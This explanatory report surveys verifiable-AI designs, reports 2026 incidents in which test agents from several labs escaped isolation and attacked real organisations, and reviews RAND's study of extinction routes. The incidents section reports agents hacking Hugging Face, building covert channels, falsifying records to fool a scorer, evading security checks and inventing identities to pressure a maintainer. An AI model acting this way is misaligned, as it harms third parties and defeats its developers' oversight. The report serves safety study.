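Their more ambitious reply is that a dangerous AI system would itself need an accurate world model to carry out a complicated plan, so such models must be possible. This is true, but the model might exist only in the system's weights, where nobody could read it. The verifier's model also has to cover every plan an attacker might choose, while the attacker needs to be right only about the parts of the world that its own plan depends on.

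This affects the formula too. Unlike a contaminant, an AI system can search through millions of plans, and it may settle on one that passes the verifier only because the engineers' model is wrong about that plan. The average error rate is then a poor guide to the plan the system picks.

### Writing down what people want

"Below 10 bar" is an unusually easy specification, but it is still incomplete, because the AI system could satisfy it by releasing poisonous gas over a nearby town. The engineers could forbid that too, but only if they anticipated it.

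A specification such as "never harm a human" would cover more, but it requires formal definitions of "harm" and "cause". Theoretical proposals exist for both, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise. People could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of injuries hospitals report, but a powerful system might find ways to lower the number without making anyone safer.

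AI can help write formal specifications, though not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey of 38 studies, found that systems for translating plain language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. It warns that this can create false assurance, because the verifier may then correctly prove the wrong statement.

Supporters reply that many useful specifications are narrow and fairly easy to define, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and spread it with drones. They would require a proof of safety from the design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drones, so that the attack could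 fail at any stage.

This is defence in depth with much stronger layers, but the layers can still share a weakness. If biologists don't yet know that a certain sequence is dangerous, the design software and the synthesiser could both fail to block it. The proofs for the drones might still help, since they don't depend on the biology.

### What no verifier can decide

Some critics think that the whole approach runs into a mathematical barrier. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their argument goes roughly like this:

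1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker that can tell whether any program would ever harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, and write a new program that runs the calculation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the calculation finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the perfect checker can't exist.

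The argument is sound, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program. Engineers can choose which programs to run. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is never to run a version that doesn't provably obey its requirements, so a version is rejected if the checker can't decide either way. The Linux operating system already applies this kind of rule to some small programs that users load into its core, rejecting any that its checker can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones. The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has, although checking every state of a real computer would usually take far too long.

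A more practical worry is that people may be unable to verify any of the programs they want. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers the intuition that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Researchers provided some evidence against this in 2009, when they proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. But seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, its designers wrote it with verification in mind, and the proof took around 20 person-years.

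Large neural networks have billions of weights and weren't designed to be verified, so Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final systems to be neural networks. They would use AI to discover useful methods, then have the AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached.

Replacing a neural network with verified code would work for only some abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that copies how she recognises her mother. If the same is true of AI systems, verified code might run a power station but couldn't hold a conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues instead leave the neural network in place and verify its outputs. That keeps its abilities but makes the safety guarantee depend more heavily on the world model.

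### From a gatekeeper to a firewall

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement, that it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

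ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but in November 2025 it cancelled that plan and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

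Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is a good precedent in an American military research programme, where verified software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even on a crewed helicopter. ARIA wants AI to make such proofs much cheaper. Its *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each one. The agency had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call.

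A verified firewall would make it harder for a hostile AI system to seize a power grid, but it wouldn't make the system itself safe. The programme, which began as an answer to the extinction problem, has therefore moved towards the architectural view, in which people strengthen the world around the model. It still faces the alignment problem, because its tools rely on AI for much of the work. Ammann lists among her open questions whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

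Progress on verifying AI agents directly is more modest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring agents while they run was the only approach in commercial use, and it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. No existing method had all five properties the survey looked for: rejecting everything unsafe, accepting everything safe, coping with large systems, interpreting specifications correctly and leaving the agent useful.

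### A predictor without goals

Bengio wants to separate understanding from acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that develops theories to explain its data and uses them to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use it to plan research, and developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents. It might also help researchers work out whether superintelligence can be built safely, and how.

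According to the proposal, models acquire goals that nobody gave them because they learn to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and because developers then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI is supposed to remove both causes.

The developers label the training data by source so that Scientist AI doesn't learn to imitate the people who wrote it. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would record that the engineer made this claim on a certain date, and treat the bridge's safety as a separate, unknown fact. The claim is evidence that the bridge is safe, but she may have made it to keep her job, so the system would learn to consider both when estimating how likely the bridge is to be safe.

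To remove the second cause, the developers never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. The system trains on a fixed set of data, and it is trained only to give the probabilities that the data and its starting assumptions justify. It can predict that publishing a forecast would cause a panic, but training gives it no reason to favor or avoid that outcome.

When the predictor checks an agent, ordinary software compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious outage without the patch and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. The software compares these risks using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Installing the patch raises the log-odds by about 1.1. If the limit on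 the increase is 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to roughly double, the software blocks the patch.

### Is the predictor likely to be honest?

Many different predictors could fit the training data about equally well, and some of them might be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance that training produces one of these:

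P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the possible untrained predictors were sorted into groups by how far they are from the correct probabilities, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

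The theorem doesn't give either number, so most of the argument is about why both should be small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. To help an agent take over, a predictor would have to consistently underestimate the danger across many questions. They expect few predictors to do this by chance, and they see nothing in the training that would favour those that do.

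Like layered safeguards, this reasoning is weaker when failures share a cause. Suppose a takeover requires 20 wrong answers, and each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong in the necessary direction. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. But a predictor that had learned to rely on reports written by other AI systems might make all 20 errors for that reason. The theorem would still hold, but R or C would be larger, so the limit would be much weaker.

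Another difficulty is that developers can reward true answers in training but can't directly reward honesty, because they can't see what a system believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent trained to answer truthfully may still behave dishonestly in situations outside its training. This result is about agents, so it applies to Scientist AI only if training accidentally produces an agent. Bengio and colleagues try to make the system's beliefs visible by having it write out the statements behind a prediction and score each one. They acknowledge that some of its knowledge might never appear in words, but argue that their limit doesn't require solving this problem fully.

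By design, the guarantee also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, malicious instructions hidden in a query, or interactions between several predictors. Nor does it cover honest mistakes. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, the predictor will miss it, just as the engineers missed the contaminant in the tank.

Even a perfectly honest predictor can influence events. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money where it is. Both predictions would come true, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the predictor didn't exist. Their 2026 version leaves the choice to the software around the predictor, which must follow written rules that outsiders can audit. *Unbiased Canonical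 Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses the same choice and also assigns it to that software, but somebody still has to decide which future the system should help bring about.

The 2026 paper is mainly a theoretical advance. For instance, it sets out what data labelling must achieve but doesn't include a finished method for doing it. The theorem gives researchers clearer assumptions to test, but it isn't yet evidence that a competitive Scientist AI would work.

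### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out his alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people could get everything they want from a superintelligence without building a single agent with goals of its own. They would use many AI services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. One might translate a document, and another might design an engine part. Services would also develop new services, so the whole collection could keep improving.

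To plan a bridge, a city could use several AI services to produce designs and others to look for faults in them. An official would then choose a design and decide what happens next. No service would need to have the goal of getting the bridge built. A later version of this idea separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple credits that version as a forerunner of guaranteed safe AI.

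Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes a similar proposal for "Tool AI". Some parts of a combined system could be opaque, but no single part would come close to general human ability, and people would make the important decisions. If a part did act by itself, its developers would have to give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and justify it.

There is less progress to report here than for the other designs. Developers often divide work among several agents with separate permissions, but the agents commonly run on the same general model, so only their permissions make them narrow. This is weaker than Drexler's proposal, because removing those permission limits would turn a narrow service back into a general agent.

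The main objection is that people can combine limited services into an agent without those limits. A programmer could write a short script that asks one service for a plan, has others carry it out, and repeats this until a bank balance reaches a target. Scientist AI has the same weakness. Someone could ask it which of 1,000 actions is most likely to make money, carry out the best one and ask again. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that economic pressure would lead people to build such agents, since a system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for a person.

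Drexler can reply that a person has to write the script, so creating the agent is a deliberate choice. This is an advantage over a model that acquires goals during training without anyone noticing. A company could also restrict which services may call one another. But combining services can be dangerous even if nobody wants an agent. For example, a service that reads customers' records and another that sends emails may each be harmless until somebody connects them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites Drexler as a researcher who has considered how interacting services could lead to catastrophe.

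### Planning within constraints

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, described his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A language model produces an answer one piece at a time, and nothing in that process requires it to work out the consequences first. LeCun's system would generate several possible sequences of actions, use a learned world model to predict where each one leads, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the task's goal. Designers can add permanent penalties or constraints that the user can't change.

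For example, a household robot might have to bring someone a kettle of boiling water as quickly as possible, without moving faster than 0.2 metres per second within a metre of a person. If the fastest route passes a child, the robot has to slow down or go round. A cleverly worded request wouldn't remove this limit, because the limit isn't set in the conversation.

This protects people only as well as the robot predicts where they will be. The tank has the same problem, but its engineers can read their world model, whereas LeCun's would be a trained neural network. An opaque simulator of this kind is at level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models. The planner may also favour routes that look fast only because the model has failed to predict that somebody will be in the way.

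In June 2025, researchers at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of about 65% to 80%. These results show that planning with a learned model can work for simple tasks. However, the tests measured whether the arm reached its goal, not whether it kept to safety constraints along the way. A failure rate of about 20% to 35% on simple tasks also makes the model a weak basis for promising that people will be safe.

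Of the four designs, this one does the least to address the reasons a capable system might have to resist shutdown. It chooses actions to minimise a cost function, so the reasoning about the cauldron-filling robot applies to it too. LeCun expects that a system won't desire power unless its designers build that desire in, but the robot would gain from disabling its off switch even without such a desire. The designers would have to add a constraint that stops the system from disabling its switch.

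### What a safer design costs

All four designs restrict what a system may do, which could make it less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls one form of this trade-off the "verifier tax". In a study of agents that handled transactions for customers, a verifier stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete tasks safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and the verifier might then block the new booking. The customer would be left without a flight even though the verifier had permitted every action the agent carried out.

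Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of the effort to fall over time, because a good specification and a good verifier can serve many systems, while testers have to examine each new AI system afresh. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI goes further, predicting that more computing power will make the system both more accurate and safer, because training has a single correct target and more computing power brings the system closer to it. If that is right, developers wouldn't have to trade safety for ability in the usual way. But this is still only a prediction, and it doesn't cover how Scientist AI would compare with an agent trained on the same computers.

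Keep The Future Human accepts that doing without general agents would delay some cures, but considers the delay worthwhile because people can build such agents later if they find a safe way. This reasoning works for humanity as a whole but less well for a single company, whose rivals may not wait. Tegmark and Omohundro also address this problem through design. They want manufacturers to make powerful chips that run only programs with a proof of safety. That would need a worldwide standard, and the chips already in data centres would still run any program.

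## What do the AI security incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to break into the computers of real organisations during tests of their hacking skill, and in several cases they succeeded. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and they switch off some of its safeguards to measure its full ability. None of the agents worked behind a verified gatekeeper. Their developers relied on isolation, monitoring and training, so the incidents show how ordinary safeguards perform when a system tries to get round them.

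### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness to break into software, then retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, which they also used as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI connected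 the two the next day.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack, some 95% of them running on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

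### What the agents were after

Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone reach the flag. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the public paper describing the test, and they concluded that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They set out to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

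Wijk and colleagues found that the agents probably attacked mainly because they hoped records stored on Hugging Face would reveal something about the scoring. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scoring was the main motive for around 60 of them. An AI system produced these counts and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

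The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their flags. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' written reasoning often shows that they realised they were doing something wrong. Investigators read it a few weeks after early accounts had suggested otherwise, such as Fortune's (2026) late-July report that the agents "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because nobody had authorised the attack. When a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as permission.

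A few agents refused to take part. Others kept some limits but ignored larger ones. One asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). They discussed this on a computer the agents had already hacked.

At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small experiments. Their reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scoring program. They also often discussed avoiding automated security checks, but rarely hiding from people. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening. None did, and one noted that it had no user to tell.

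These findings call for caution because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced it. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, Sol's summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied, but they couldn't rule it out.

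### Anthropic's tests and the AI Security Institute's

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left the models with internet access, although their instructions said they had none.

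Three different models were responsible, and they behaved differently:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one in the test. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted beforehand that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
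- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the company was real, it stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month, though it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. By the institute's count, quoted in Cyber Daily, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One model took 17 of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of the actions to an agent running on Mythos 5 and a couple to one running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

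Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a publicly shared software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July. All the attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

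### Known faults with known remedies

Security engineers have known how to fix many of these faults for decades. OpenAI's agents shared one set of login details for the software service, which broke the rule of least privilege. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines were online. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

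OpenAI also had several chances to intervene before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found another message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the software service, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They repaired it, but the leaders of the response didn't understand that agents had been communicating through it. Testing resumed on 7 July.

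Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings, as did IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published documents name nobody with the authority to pull back a model already in use. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue seems to show a similar gap. After the attack, the company promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

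Anthropic attributes its own incidents largely to system design, describing them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models were instructed to attack, acted on the assumption that their targets were fictional, and used only basic techniques. The company says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions.

OpenAI makes a similar claim. In a later experiment, its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is strong evidence that the surrounding system matters, but that reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers fell in the same proportion, 700 would become seven, and it took only one agent to find working Hugging Face passwords and share them with the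 rest. A smaller group might not have progressed as far, though.

### Why the faults mattered

The weak isolation led to break-ins because the agents looked for ways out, whereas ordinary software on a misconfigured machine would have done no harm. People who see extinction as a distinct problem expect this behaviour from capable systems. In July, for example, OpenAI rebuilt the software service, blocking the route it knew about and wiping the message board in the process. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had found other ways to send messages and reach the internet.

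These were hacking tests, which explains the agents' hacking fairly well in Anthropic's incidents and partly in AISI's. Out-Law reports that the institute hadn't explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing online. But a human tester probably wouldn't need to be told not to invent people to pressure a stranger.

The incidents OpenAI recorded before the attack are harder to explain this way. On 8 May, during training, an agent couldn't reach the files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into the shared software service to get them. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Neither task involved hacking. The second agent received a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the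 task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that unauthorised messages between agents became more serious.

This is the same kind of misalignment as in the racing game, where the agent collected points instead of finishing the race, but these agents were much more capable. It also fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since agents with different tasks all sought passwords, internet access and control of shared machines. Of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample, 66 gave such things as a reason for joining the attack.

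Some of the agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, so that others could learn about the scoring program. In one exchange, an agent gave another permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The agents did not behave as though staying switched on mattered to them in itself. This is consistent with the reasoning about shutdown, in which survival is a means to a goal. If a thousand agents are working on the same problem, any one of them can stop without much loss to the others. A developer who looks only for agents that protect themselves could therefore miss a group that is cooperating against its instructions.

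Cooperation is the most worrying part of the Hugging Face case. Carlsmith, who analysed how AI agents might take over by working together, suggested blocking the channels they could use to coordinate. OpenAI hadn't given these agents a channel, but they made one. One agent then handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed others to recruit volunteers. The collaboration was often clumsy, with agents interfering with one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. OpenAI believes the tendency to cooperate came from training agents to work in teams, a skill it wants them to have.

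### Which remedy would have been enough?

If better security and a better-behaved model would each have prevented an incident, we can't use that incident to decide which view is right. The table shows how this test applies to each case.

| Case | Would ordinary security practice have prevented it? | Would a better-behaved model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Probably. Stopping the test after the June alert would have prevented this attack. | Probably. An agent could have reported that its task seemed impossible and stopped. |
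| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes. The machines only had to be offline, as the instructions claimed. | Only in part. It could have stopped on realising that the company was real, but it was already attacking by then. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, for the same reason. | Probably. It could have held back while there was any doubt that the internet was simulated. |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes, for the same reason. | Unclear. It did stop, but only after breaking in. |
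| AISI's agents | Only by restricting the internet access that the test was meant to include. | Probably. In 112 of the 122 runs, agents took no such action. |

The incident involving Anthropic's research model best supports the architectural view. The model behaved better than the other two but still broke into a company, because someone had connected it to the internet and told it that it was offline. A well-meaning system can do harm if it has false information, and more alignment training won't necessarily fix that.

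AISI's case suggests the opposite. The institute was testing what agents would do with open internet access, so cutting them off would have defeated the purpose. It could have watched them live or limited which sites they could contact. Beyond that, it relied on the agents' judgement, as any company does when it gives an agent a browser and a task. But the agents' instructions were vague and the institute had disabled some safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour would remain under normal conditions.

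The answers for Hugging Face are less certain than "probably" may suggest. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. However, the company improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, and no monitor in July could have been built with that knowledge. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on call had let the test continue.

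It is also uncertain whether OpenAI could have trained a better-behaved model. OpenAI has identified habits that training reinforced, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that these caused the attack. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to answer such questions, which could take weeks or months.

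Comparing Anthropic's three models doesn't settle whether more advanced models behave better. The newest model behaved best, and Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. But each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 seems to have taken nearly all the unsanctioned actions, even though it was newer than Opus 4.7.

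### What the laboratories changed

By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming under new controls. The pause delayed OpenAI's work but didn't stop it for long. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

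Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company temporarily halted training and reorganised some of its work. AISI also ended the tests it was running.

Most of OpenAI's technical changes are standard security engineering. The company is putting risky work in more isolated environments, with separate network controls inside and outside each one, so that a single failure doesn't open a way out. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever those at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reward-based training or in tests. For models as capable as Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

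OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. The company evidently doesn't think containment alone is enough.

The new alarm system is faster than the old one, but still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an hour could pass between detection and the pause. The agents in July posted nearly 600 messages and files an hour on average, and far more at the peak of the attack. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. This would remove most of the delay, but false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work.

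### Learning from mistakes, or luck with weak systems?

People regained control in every case and used what they had learned. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover break-ins that at least two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed. AISI launched an investigation within an hour of discovering its agents' activity. The aviation industry learns from accidents in a similar way, and these responses are better evidence for gradual improvement than a promise to be careful.

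But people learned more slowly before the attack, when the evidence was inside one company and the damage was small. OpenAI first saw a message board about six weeks before the break-in. AISI's trouble began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its test agents had attacked another company.

The recovery was also partly lucky. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but couldn't find out what it was. Hugging Face didn't shut out the remaining agents until the following day. Over the next six days, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of them ran on a different model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

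The agents were also easy to study. They crashed the service they depended on, discussed their plans in writing, and made little effort to hide from people. They also misunderstood their test. If they had understood it, they would have submitted the flags they had and received full marks, and OpenAI might have seen only surprisingly good results. That would have been much better for Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had less reason to investigate.

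*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. If so, its value depends on whether the repairs still work for more capable models. Stronger isolation may keep working for some time, because it doesn't require anyone to know what an agent is thinking. The monitoring is more fragile because it relies heavily on written reasoning. The July agents produced a lot of it, but OpenAI has since found it harder to monitor in Astra.

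## How would a loss of control lead to extinction, and are there other routes?

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked another company for several days without anyone at OpenAI realising, but nobody died. Human extinction would require the deaths of more than eight billion people spread across the world, most of whom would be trying to survive. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could cause human extinction.

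### RAND's three scenarios

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes the study he worked on with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

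The RAND researchers chose three dangers that people often regard as threats to human existence. The table gives their verdict on each, as quoted from the study in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | What extinction would require | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosions, fallout and a nuclear winter that leave no survivors | There are too few warheads, and people are too spread out. | The team found no plausible way. |
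| Pathogens | A pandemic that kills nearly everyone, then further action against the survivors | Isolated communities would cut themselves off. | The team couldn't rule it out. |
| Geoengineering | Secret, large-scale production of very powerful greenhouse gases | International monitors would have to miss a huge industrial effort. | This is a true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. |

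The first two verdicts depend on how many survivors a species needs to recover. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team estimated that the world's nuclear arsenal of just over 12,000 warheads would raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and couldn't contaminate all the world's farmland. Ordinary global warming would drive people towards the poles without killing them all, but much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted that this might refute its own hypothesis.

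Vermeer concluded that extinction would be "very hard" for an AI system to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. The system would need four things:

1. *An aim.* It would have to set out to cause extinction.
2. *Physical reach.* It would need control of the weapons, factories or other equipment that create the threat.
3. *Deception.* It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough.
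4. *Independence.* It would have to keep working after society collapsed, because it would still have survivors to deal with.

The team thought that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. This is encouraging for the architectural view, because it gives designers several places to intervene. For example, least privilege limits physical reach. The independence requirement may give people the most warning. Today's data centres would soon stop if nobody ran the power stations or replaced broken parts, so an AI system would need people to keep it running until robots could do that work.

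The obstacles are weaker when threats are combined. According to the study, an attacker could use several methods together, so that no single one had to kill everybody, and the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal by two sceptics of AI extinction finds the study's verdicts inconsistent. They see no reason why an AI system that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. They also think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. That is a good reason for governments to care about more than extinction, but it doesn't affect what the study found about extinction.

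### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and campaigns on threats to humanity, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods. Analysts can only examine methods they can think of, and a far more capable system might find others.

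This does limit any such study, but, like Yudkowsky's chess comparison, it lets someone dismiss an obstacle without explaining how a system could overcome it. Some obstacles also apply to any method, such as having to reach people on remote islands and in submarines.

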